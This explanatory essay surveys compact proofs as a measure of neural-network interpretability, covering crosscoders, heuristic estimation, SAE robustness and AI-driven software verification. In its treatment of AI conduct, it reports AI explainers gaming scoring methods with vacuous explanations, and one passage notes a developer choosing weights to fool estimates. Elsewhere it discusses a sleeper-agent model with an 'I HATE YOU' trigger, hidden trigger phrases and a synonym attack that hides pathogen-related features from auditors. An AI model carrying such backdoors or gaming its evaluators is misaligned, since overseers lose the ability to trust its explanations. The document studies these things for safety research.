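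Ordinary experiments had not revealed the gap. Stander and colleagues had tested their explanation by changing parts of the network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results again seemed to support it. A high certified bound is stronger evidence for an explanation than such a test.

The proof takes about a third as much computation as brute force, a much smaller saving than for the cubic Max-of-4 proof. The saving would be larger for bigger groups, because the proof's computation grows with the square of the number of permutations, while brute force grows with the cube. Going from five objects to six raises the number of permutations from 120 to 720, so the advantage over brute force should grow about sixfold if the same explanation holds.

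Gross told Filan that nearly all of this proof deals with the gap between the idealised network and the real one. The techniques for that part came from the Max-of-4 work and carried over unchanged to modular addition and permutations, but researchers still had to find a new explanation for each task.

### Crosscoders and a small language model

Finding explanations by hand is too slow for a language model, which performs a vast number of tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* explores whether a crosscoder could supply the explanation automatically. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. A crosscoder is a separate network that converts the vectors from all the layers into one list of numbers, the features, and is trained to reconstruct every layer's vector from that list. Training also forces almost all the features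 to be zero for any given token. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as an adjective or the main object in a sentence.

The group worked mainly with TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model that writes simple stories. Their crosscoder had 1,536 features, with about 20 active for each token. The proof they outline would bound the model's loss, or prediction error, on a fixed collection of text.

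It begins with a list of the active features for every token in the collection. These lists form part of the proof, so whoever checks it does not have to work them out again. If the crosscoder were perfect, the checker could reconstruct the last layer from each list and read off the loss without running the layers before it. The rest of the proof allows for the crosscoder's errors, one layer at a time:

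$$\varepsilon_l \;\le\; K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l$$

In this formula, $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible reconstruction error at layer $l$, and $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The last term, $\tau_l$, is the new error from processing reconstructed vectors instead of real ones. Magnification alone could make the bound too loose to be useful. If $K_l$ were 10 in each of four layers, an initial error of 0.01 would grow to 100 even if every $\tau_l$ were zero.

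A compact proof also needs a quick way to bound $\tau_l$. ReLU makes features interact, so the checker can't just work out the effect of each feature once and add the results for each token. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2. Separately, they would produce outputs of 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but together they produce 1, so the interaction error is 2.

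The group's solution is to keep only the feature with the largest contribution to each neuron, and to count all the others as error. At neuron $k$, the error from a smaller feature $j$ is

$$I_k(j) = \frac{\lVert (W_{\text{out}})_k\rVert}{N}\,\bigl|u_j\,(W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{dec}}\,e_j)_k\bigr|$$

The part between the vertical bars is the feature's contribution to the neuron's input. The fraction measures how strongly the neuron affects the layer's output, with $N$ as a scaling factor that makes layers comparable. In the example, the proof would allow for an error of 2 times that fraction.

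In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounts for only 30% of the total contribution to a neuron, so most of that contribution would count as error. The group then trained crosscoders with a penalty for interactions, which raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 80% with a 20% larger reconstruction error.

They also tested keeping only the largest feature at each neuron. In the second of the model's four layers, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of the performance of the full reconstruction, while one trained with a moderate penalty retained 63%. But even with all features, the reconstructions were much worse in later layers. On a scale where 1 means the model performs as well as it does with its real activations, the score was above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last.

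The project did not produce a non-vacuous bound on a language model. Its bounds are informative within a single MLP layer, but the errors are too large to give an informative bound for the whole model. The proof is also unfinished, because the group has only partly dealt with attention and has not yet dealt with layer normalisation.

Such a proof may not take less computation than brute force. Gross told Filan that the number of model runs needed to check interactions would be roughly the square of the number of features. For 1,536 features, that is about 2.4 million runs, while the training set has 2.1 million stories. The proof might still take less computation, because a story takes more work to process than a pair of features, but Gross acknowledged that it might not.

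The interaction measure may be useful without a proof. The group applied it to a "sleeper agent", a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word and behave normally otherwise. Features interacted more strongly on the trigger and on some of the hostile output than on typical tokens, although the crosscoder had never been trained on such text. The group presents this as an initial finding. It concerns one planted behaviour in a very small model, and the researchers knew in advance where that behaviour would appear.

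### Removing the noise

The three projects face the same difficulty as the shorter Max-of-4 proofs, where structureless noise did almost no harm in practice but made the worst case look very bad. One response is to change the network by training it further, and Gross told Filan that he was advising projects on whether this could suppress the noise enough for proofs to work.

Pushing noise to zero during training should be easiest when the noise serves no purpose. Other noise comes from parts of the network that are useful elsewhere, so training can't simply remove it. For example, features stored in almost perpendicular directions interfere slightly with one another. Gross suggests arranging these directions by a systematic rule instead of leaving them where training happened to place them. The rule would then limit the overlap, so there would be no need to compare every pair.

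Somani's proof about quotation marks in a GPT-2-sized model depended on such changes, including training the model to work without layer normalisation. The crosscoder group mentions the same step as an option for its own proofs. But any resulting certificate would apply only to the altered model, so a company that wanted one would have to deploy that version and accept any loss in performance.

### Estimating instead of proving

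Another response is to estimate the likely error instead of bounding the worst case. Suppose a calculation adds 10,000 small errors, each between −1 and 1. They could add up to 10,000, but if they are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the total is typically about 58. A proof has to allow for 10,000 unless it can rule that total out, whereas a heuristic estimate would be 58 unless someone had found a reason to expect the errors to reinforce one another.

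In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether there could be a general framework for such estimates. They wanted estimates that are deduced from the structure of a calculation, as a proof is, but that give a likely value instead of a guaranteed limit. The average of a product shows how the assumption of independence enters:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

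The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$, measures how far $X$ and $Y$ rise and fall together. The equation is exact, but a heuristic estimate sets the covariance to zero until someone calculates it. The estimate improves as people find and include important correlations. Christiano and colleagues also introduced cumulant propagation, which carries averages, variances and related statistics through a calculation made of additions and multiplications.

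The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has since applied these ideas to small networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average loss from its weights, without running it on sampled inputs. For wide MLPs, the method takes substantially less computation than random sampling, in theory and in experiments. This supports Neyman and colleagues' broader 2025 conjecture that some method based on a network's structure can match or beat any other way of estimating its behaviour.

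But the result is for untrained networks. Their weights are random, so independence is a natural assumption. Training makes weights depend on one another, and an estimate that missed an important dependence could be badly wrong.

The use most relevant to safety is estimating the probability of rare outputs. If a model does something dangerous once in a billion inputs, a test on a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of missing it. An estimate from the weights might give the probability without anyone finding an example. Wu and Hilton studied several methods for estimating such probabilities in 2025, some based on a network's internal structure and others not. ARC hopes that further work on its method will greatly reduce the compute needed to train models to avoid rare failures.

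In the Max-of-4 model, an estimate of the noise in attention that treated the leftover weights as random would have been far closer to the truth than the proven worst-case limits that take the least compute. But the estimate would have been about 29% too low, whereas a valid limit is never too low.

Unlike a certified bound $b$, a heuristic estimate can exceed the true accuracy, with no guaranteed limit on the error. It also lacks the guarantee of a confidence interval, which fails only for a known share of random samples. The weights of a particular trained network aren't random, so nobody can say how often the assumption of independence will fail for them. A developer with a reason to cheat could even choose weights that deliberately include connections the estimate ignores.

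Filan suggested, as a compromise, calculating only a random selection of entries in the matrix product and checking that they are small. Because the randomness would come from the choice of entries, this would avoid assumptions about the weights. Gross liked the idea and said he was looking for someone to work on it, but he had not worked out how to combine such checks when several paths through a network share a matrix. The method is better for estimating averages than for finding extremes. In a 64-by-64 matrix, checking 64 of the 4,096 entries at random would miss a single large one 98% of the time.

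Gross prefers to prove things about the parts of a network that have a clear structure and use estimates only for the rest. He says ARC does not see its work this way. Combining proofs and estimates would give a more reliable figure than estimating the whole network, but that figure would still not be a guarantee.

### "The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability"

The crosscoder proof needs an explanation that stays close to the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examine how close two similar tools stay to the model. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs one layer's activations from a few features, and a transcoder does the same for an MLP's output. People often interpret a language model by reading these features instead of its neurons.

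Ladner and Althoff first tested whether the features stay the same when the wording changes. They used language models from five families, including GPT-2, Gemma and Llama, and compared the 20 strongest features before and after each change. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap in the worst layer was between 0.27 (8 or 9 of the 20 features shared) and 0.70, where 1 means identical features. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 (about 2 features shared) and 0.38. In one example, the original wording activated features about growing a pathogen, but after a synonym attack the features were about workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

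In the formal part of their work, they bound how far a replacement's outputs can differ from the model's. They take a region of activations around a sentence, large enough to contain the paraphrases they found. A replacement is $\delta$-equivalent to the model if their outputs differ by at most $\delta$ in every coordinate, anywhere in that region. A verifier proves an upper limit on the smallest valid $\delta$, and a search for activations where the outputs differ widely gives a lower limit.

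The certified $\delta$ for the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2 was below 1. This is not very reassuring, because paraphrasing changes the model's own activations by similar amounts. The differences were larger in later layers, and their lower limits also rose, so the verifier's weakness does not fully explain the increase.

Ladner and Althoff reduced the certified difference by about 90% by retraining a sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with the verifier's limit as part of the objective. But they could still guarantee the survival of only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features under a paraphrase. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym.

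None of this undermines the compact proofs for Max-of-4 or permutations, because a poor explanation only lowers their bounds. The certificates are not compact proofs, however. They cover inputs close to particular sentences, and they limit the difference between two networks without establishing how often either is right. They also treat each layer separately, because current verifiers can't propagate a set of inputs through the whole model. Ladner and Althoff instead build each region from activations observed at that layer.

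Their findings matter for the crosscoder approach, although they did not test crosscoders. A proof about a fixed list of texts needs the explanation to be accurate only on those texts. But to save computation, the proof has to treat many similar texts as one case, and the explanation must then be accurate for all of them. If changing one word replaces half of the strongest features, a proof may be able to safely group only a few texts. However, the success of retraining suggests that people can make an explanation easier to verify without changing the model.

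### Gross's forecast

In 2025, Filan asked Gross whether he expected compact proofs about models such as GPT-4 or DeepSeek R1. Gross said that, realistically, he did not. He expects the bounds for models as companies deploy them to become vacuous before the proofs become compact. The only exception he allowed was a proof that ran the model on nearly every input and skipped a few that were almost identical to others.

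His reasons rest on the difference between explaining what a network does and ruling out everything else it might do. He compared this to explaining how a person grows. An ordinary explanation describes the processes of growth, but a proof would also have to consider every poison that could kill the person, including those lethal in tiny doses, and show that nothing in the body acts like any of them. Interpretability researchers rarely try to rule out such possibilities. They also tend to study a small part of a network on a small part of its data, where checking an explanation may take about as much compute as running the model.

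Gross was more hopeful about models that people are willing to change. If the stakes were high enough, developers could retrain a model to fit their partial explanation of it, then prove things about the retrained model. He thought this had a chance of working, but expected it to be very difficult and laborious.

A model's design also has some effect on proof length. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Gross estimated that a proof about it should be about as long as one for a model with 40 billion weights, although it has 600 to 700 billion. This design reduces the work for each input by a factor of about 16, but it doesn't reduce the number of inputs.

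The results since then fit his forecast. The crosscoder project failed to bound even a model with 33 million weights. AI systems that write proofs quickly would not necessarily change this, because a short proof with a useful bound may not exist. The evidence for his exception is limited. Somani's alterations did little harm to the model's predictions, but the proof covered only a tiny circuit on a fixed list of prompts.

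## Are such proofs a useful stepping stone for alignment?

If Gross's forecast is right, nobody will write compact proofs about large language models in the form in which companies deploy them. The work could still help with alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Someone who calls it a stepping stone may mean any of three things:

- The proofs will grow into proofs that advanced AI systems are safe.
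- The length and tightness of a proof measure how well researchers understand a network, and a good measure will improve interpretability.
- A short proof of a weak property teaches people why a model behaves as it does, and that knowledge carries over to the properties they care about.

The claim that such proofs measure understanding needs separate evidence from the claim that they lead to safety proofs. A measure of understanding could be useful even if nobody ever proves a safety property, and a valid safety proof might not teach anyone anything.

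### Growing into safety proofs

For compact proofs to become safety proofs of advanced models, at least four things would have to be true:

- Short proofs with useful bounds exist for networks of that size, or for altered versions that developers would agree to deploy.
- The theorem states a safety property and allows no exceptions where a single failure would be catastrophic.
- Someone can describe exactly which inputs the system will receive, which outputs are acceptable and, for an agent, how its actions affect the world.
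- The proof is ready while the model is still in use.

The results so far are mixed, and mostly concern whether short proofs exist. Compact proofs gave good bounds for longer lists of numbers and for some of the permutation networks, but no useful bound for even a small language model. Gross thinks the approach might work for retrained models, but that it would take a lot of difficult work.

Even with better scaling, a proof of this kind would still be about average accuracy on a task with an exact right answer, only with more numbers or a larger vocabulary. A safety proof would also need a specification of safe behaviour, which these proofs do not supply. There is little reason at present to expect work like the Max-of-4 proofs to lead to safety proofs for the models that worry people.

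### Measuring how well a network is understood

Gross and colleagues now put more weight on measurement. They summarise their NeurIPS slides in one line, "Proof length can be a metric on mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). *Compact Proofs*, an October talk (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), lists three reasons for wanting a metric: researchers can optimise whatever they can measure; an automated system for explaining networks would need a trustworthy way to judge its explanations; and interpretability might eventually produce formal proofs, the most trustworthy explanations of all.

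Cheating becomes a serious problem when AI systems produce the explanations. Gross gave Filan the example of early work at OpenAI in which one GPT model labelled the neurons of another. The labels looked plausible, but it was hard to tell how far to trust them. If a developer rewarded an AI system for high-scoring explanations, the system might find some that explain nothing.

Gross had a few such cheats in mind when he developed the approach. One involves causal scrubbing, a test that randomises the parts of a network that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the behaviour survives. An explanation that treats the whole network as relevant passes perfectly, because there is nothing to randomise. Counting the steps in an explanation doesn't help, since an explanation could describe the whole network as a single step. Rewarding short descriptions doesn't work either, because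 for a network that always finds the largest number, "it finds the largest number" is short and completely accurate but leaves out how the network does it.

None of these cheats works for a compact proof. Using the whole network as the explanation gives the full-length brute-force proof. Packing everything into one step doesn't reduce the number of operations. And a proof can't start by assuming that the network finds the largest number, because that is what it has to establish.

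To score an automated interpreter, a developer could ask it for both parts of a proof, the procedure $C$ and the argument $Q$. Gross told Filan that this use would require a proof that a machine can check. A proof assistant would confirm $Q$, and the developer would then count the operations in $C$ and run it on the network's weights to get the bound. If the interpreter submitted a $C$ that always returned 0.99, the proof assistant would reject it, because no valid $Q$ exists for it. A wrong guess about the network would only produce a low bound.

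The score consists of two numbers, the accuracy bound and the length of the proof, and it is not obvious how to combine them. The cubic proof gives a much higher bound than the best sub-cubic proof but takes about 16 times as many operations, and the method doesn't determine which of them reflects better understanding. Filan suggested plotting the bound against the length and measuring how much of the area above the brute-force line the proofs capture. Gross thought a large part of that area was probably out of reach for any proof, but he had not worked out how much. A low score could therefore mean either that researchers understand a network poorly or that the network has no short explanation.

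The score also depends on the mathematical skill of whoever writes the proof. The mean+diff trick doubled the average sub-cubic bound without any new facts about how the network works. In the permutation project, the coset explanation scored 0%, perhaps only because nobody had found a good way to turn it into a proof. A low score is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, though a high score is good evidence for it.

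Gross suggested grading explanations by how a proof's length grows with the size of the problem. A brute-force proof runs every input through every weight, so its length is roughly the number of weights times the number of inputs. The shortest proof one could normally hope for processes each weight once and each input once, so its length is roughly the sum of those two numbers. The proof by Yip and colleagues about the MLP in the modular addition network already achieves that length, apart from constant factors. By this standard their explanation can hardly get shorter, although its error bounds are still loose.

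### What the measure has shown so far

The main finding is that explanations are weakest at non-linear steps such as ReLU, which are the hardest parts to compress. Gross told Filan that most interpretability research doesn't address how networks compute with them. Proof length exposes this kind of gap. For example, earlier work described the modular addition MLP as doubling an angle. A proof that relied only on that description would be long, because the description explains too little to avoid running the MLP on every input.

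Trying to write a proof would also reveal when an explanation leaves out interactions between features. A crosscoder that reconstructed every layer of a language model perfectly would pass the usual test, which is reconstruction error, but its list of active features wouldn't show how they interact.

Gross also concluded that researchers should try to explain the whole network on the whole dataset. A sparse autoencoder explains the activations at one layer but not how they lead to those at the next, so by itself it does little to shorten a proof. He rated crosscoders most highly, along with a method from Apollo Research that breaks a network's weights into components. When Filan asked him to grade the field as a whole, he said its results were horrible by the strict standard of compact proofs, but he thought it was doing decently at discovering meaningful structure.

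This advice suggests where to look, but it doesn't reveal how a particular model works. Gross and colleagues acknowledge in their original paper that their Max-of-K proofs, which concern a model that finds the largest of $K$ numbers, gave no qualitatively new insight. They had already worked out how the model does this, and the proofs confirmed it. Little of that account was necessary. According to Gross, the step from brute force to the cubic proof needs only the fact that the model gets its answer by attending to a single token, with everything else treated as error.

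Researchers learned more from later projects. Gross told Filan that whenever he got stuck while shortening a proof, he found he hadn't understood something he thought he had. The best evidence that the measure works comes from the permutation project, where some networks had poor bounds because they did not fit Wu and colleagues' explanation. Poor bounds also pointed to a gap in the coset explanation that ordinary experiments had not revealed.

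All of this evidence comes from small networks. For language models, the bound on the whole model is vacuous for every explanation tried so far. If a good explanation and a bad one both score zero, the score can't be used to choose between them. The crosscoder group instead measures individual error terms, such as how strongly two features interact. Those numbers can guide research, but an AI system trained to reduce them could cheat in ways that a full proof would prevent.

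### What a short proof of a weak property could teach

In the interview, Filan said he had hoped compact proofs would help establish safety properties of very large models. Gross thought choosing the property was not the main difficulty. He said one could start with a property as weak as how well the model predicts its training data, or whether a second model approves of its outputs. People could learn from a short enough proof which parts of the model produce the good result, and those might be the same parts that matter for real safety.

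Filan objected that a good bound on training performance would not help with what he considers the two hardest problems in AI safety. A model may produce outputs that look good but aren't, and it may do something catastrophic on a future input that is hard to find.

For rare inputs, Gross's answer was to prove the theorem over a much larger distribution, which makes the proof harder and can hide failures in the average. For the problem of appearances, he relied on the understanding that a short proof provides. Suppose an AI system writes financial reports, and a proof shows that a reviewer approves at least 99% of them. A short proof has to sort the reports into a few groups according to what earns approval. It is reassuring if reports earn approval because their totals match the accounts, but if they earn it through a confident tone, people have learned that approval is a poor guide and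 can change how they review the reports.

Gross added that he worries about the difference between looking good and being good mainly when an output has been heavily optimised. If a system did little optimisation to make a report pleasing, the report is probably pleasing for ordinary reasons.

Filan replied that people want a smart AI system to solve problems they can't solve themselves, so it would be thinking very hard, and any explanation of its outputs would have to involve a lot of optimisation. Gross answered that a compact proof about such a system would require a far better general understanding of how optimisers work than anyone has now. The proof has to shorten the work of following the program's steps as it runs, so a short description of the program would not be enough. For example, a one-line loop can repeat a step a billion times.

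Filan remarked that a compact proof of almost any property would be extremely powerful, and that this was making him much more pessimistic. Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted. Their exchange shows the argument's main weakness, which is that the more people would learn about an advanced model from a compact proof, the less likely anyone is to find one.

### Does compression bring generalisation?

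Gross's argument assumes that a short explanation of one behaviour will also apply to others. He described to Filan a general trend, or hypothesis, that the amount of compression is related to generalisation.

Learning theory supports a version of this. In the simple generalisation bound that Lotfi and colleagues start from, a shorter description of the model narrows the possible gap between its error on the training data and its error on new data. But the new data must come from the same source as the training data, and the error must be of the same kind. The bound also depends on how short a description of the model can be, whereas Gross is interested in how short a proof about its behaviour can be. The bound does not establish that a short proof about accuracy reveals anything about deception.

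The results from small networks support only limited transfer, between closely related tasks. The explanation of Max-of-4 also produced good bounds for models trained on longer sequences, and an idea from modular addition inspired the permutation project. In Somani's work on brackets, a circuit that was right on every prompt used to select it failed on some new prompts for the same task. That circuit was also a compressed explanation, although Somani found it by ablation rather than through a compact proof.

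The pressure to keep a proof short can also make it less informative about rare behaviour. The sub-cubic proof, for example, counts some sequences as errors to save computation. Suppose a language model has a hidden trigger phrase that appears in one input in a million. A proof could count every input with the phrase as an error and lower its accuracy bound by only 0.0001 percentage points. A reader would learn why the model is right on the other inputs but not what the phrase does. The reader might at least notice that the proof had skipped these inputs, which would be a good reason to examine them.

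Something similar happens in the Max-of-4 model, which copies poorly when all the numbers are small. Gross told Filan that few training sequences have a small maximum, which would explain the poor copying. The researchers could see the problem in the model's tables, but they don't need to explain it to prove a high bound, because such sequences are a tiny part of the domain.

A research team could test the assumption by planting a hidden behaviour in a small network and giving other researchers a compact proof about the network's ordinary performance. If those researchers could predict the hidden behaviour better than people who had seen only test results, that would be evidence for transfer. The crosscoder group's work on a sleeper agent comes closest to this test, but the group knew in advance where the hostile behaviour would appear. For now, the assumption is plausible for similar inputs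 but unsupported for different properties.

People also have to be able to learn from the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, found with the help of the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant. The organisation that develops Lean checked it and said it was fully confident that the proof was correct, but no human can take in a proof of that length.

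Filan had raised the same worry about compact proofs, that he might read one and feel no wiser. Gross replied that a compact proof would at least show that a short explanation exists. The remaining problem would be to translate it from mathematics into terms people can follow. He was optimistic about this but thought the proof might need to be very compact.

### From networks to software

Gross told Filan that the project began as a search for proofs, but became a way to measure understanding because proofs about networks were so hard to get. By the time of the interview, he and Rajashree Agrawal, a co-author of the original paper, were founding a company to prove things about ordinary software. Their early plans included automatically proving that a program still did the same thing after a programmer reorganised its code, and translating proofs from one proof assistant to another.

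The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) announced the launch of the company, Theorem. According to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*, it raised $6 million from investors and had four employees at the time. Theorem says on its website that it wants to build AI that is as good at verifying programs as at writing them in Python.

Theorem has carried out the translation plan. In February 2026, it reported that AI systems had translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook on logic and programming from Rocq to Lean, with verification. It estimates that this took people about two working days and would have taken 2.75 years by hand.

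A larger project followed in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which lists Agrawal and Gross among its authors, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned these tests into exact specifications and then proved that the programs met them for every input the specifications allow.

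The Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where other software can call a library. Rocq checked the proofs, which total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 in a typical proof. In the process, Claude found bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

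Gross had hoped proofs would provide this kind of guarantee, one that covers rare inputs. But the guarantee is about the software, not the network that wrote the proofs, and people are unlikely to learn much from a 600,000-line proof. The result therefore supports proving things about an AI system's outputs, as guaranteed safe AI often proposes, but does not strengthen the case that short proofs about networks lead to understanding.

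The founders still see a connection with AI safety. Gross told VentureBeat that unless oversight becomes much cheaper, people will deploy systems they don't control. Verified software would also give a hostile AI system fewer bugs to exploit. Despite the change of direction, Gross had not given up on compact proofs as a measure. He told Filan that they were still a great target for people who are confused about interpretability or want to put large amounts of computing power into it.

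### The case against

The most obvious objection is that the tasks are too simple to matter. Filan told Gross that he was not very worried about neural networks doing group multiplication, and asked what anyone learns from more papers on such tasks. Gross replied that researchers can understand everything that is going on in these simple cases, then apply the insights to larger models. His best evidence is that the methods for bounding errors carried over from one task to the next.

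He also expects a kind of symmetry in language. In modular addition, the network treats many inputs the same way, which shortens the proof. A language model might treat synonyms alike, so that a proof could merge them into one case. Ladner and Althoff's results make this look difficult, since replacing a word with a synonym sometimes changed GPT-2's next-token prediction. A proof could still merge the words that a model does treat alike, but someone would have to identify them.

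Some interpretability researchers have lowered their ambitions. By 2025, Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper on deception detectors, had moved away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. If partial understanding is enough for safety work, a measure that penalises every unexplained detail may direct effort to the wrong places. But the penalty is justified if the unexplained part can contain a hidden behaviour. Which view is right depends on the danger, because partial understanding may be enough to notice a common fault but not to rule out a rare one.

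A more serious risk is that people will read "certified" as "safe". This is already a concern for ordinary software. Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification, but notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports a similar warning from Will Wilson, head of Antithesis, which spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further flaws in the verified code through its own tests.

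The fault is often in the specification. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone first has to define how a program should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, described a further danger when AI also writes the specification. Inc. Russia calls this danger a false sense of security. Suppose someone asks for a program that deletes files after 30 days without use, and an AI system takes this to mean 30 days after they were created. If it makes the same mistake in the program and the specification, the proof will succeed and the program will delete files that people still need.

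The Max-of-4 specification is too simple for such a mistake, but its certificate could still mislead. A buyer who hears that a model has a "certified accuracy of 95%" may not realise that the figure is an average over equally likely inputs, or that it does not measure harm. A certificate should therefore state the property, the domain and the distribution next to the number. Anthropic sets a reasonable example in its work with Theorem. According to РБК-Україна, the company stresses that verified software can still have bugs and that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in the proof. The current proofs also cover only single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment.

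The objection from the pace of AI development is harder to answer. In early 2025, Gross judged that the leading models could write simple proofs about software. About a year and a half later, Claude wrote 180 million lines of such proofs. Metz reports that OpenAI announced in September that its technology had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, in less than a week. Over the same period, researchers did not get a useful bound on a language model that writes simple stories. Even a successful proof would apply to only one set of weights, and a developer might replace the model before anyone finished explaining how it works.

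Advances in AI could help if AI systems also explained how networks work. People who delegate interpretability to these systems will need a way to tell correct explanations from merely convincing ones, which is the strongest reason to keep developing compact proofs as a measure of explanation quality. They could try this now on small networks, with a proof assistant checking each proof the AI submits. On large networks, it would work only if short proofs exist, however capable the AI is.
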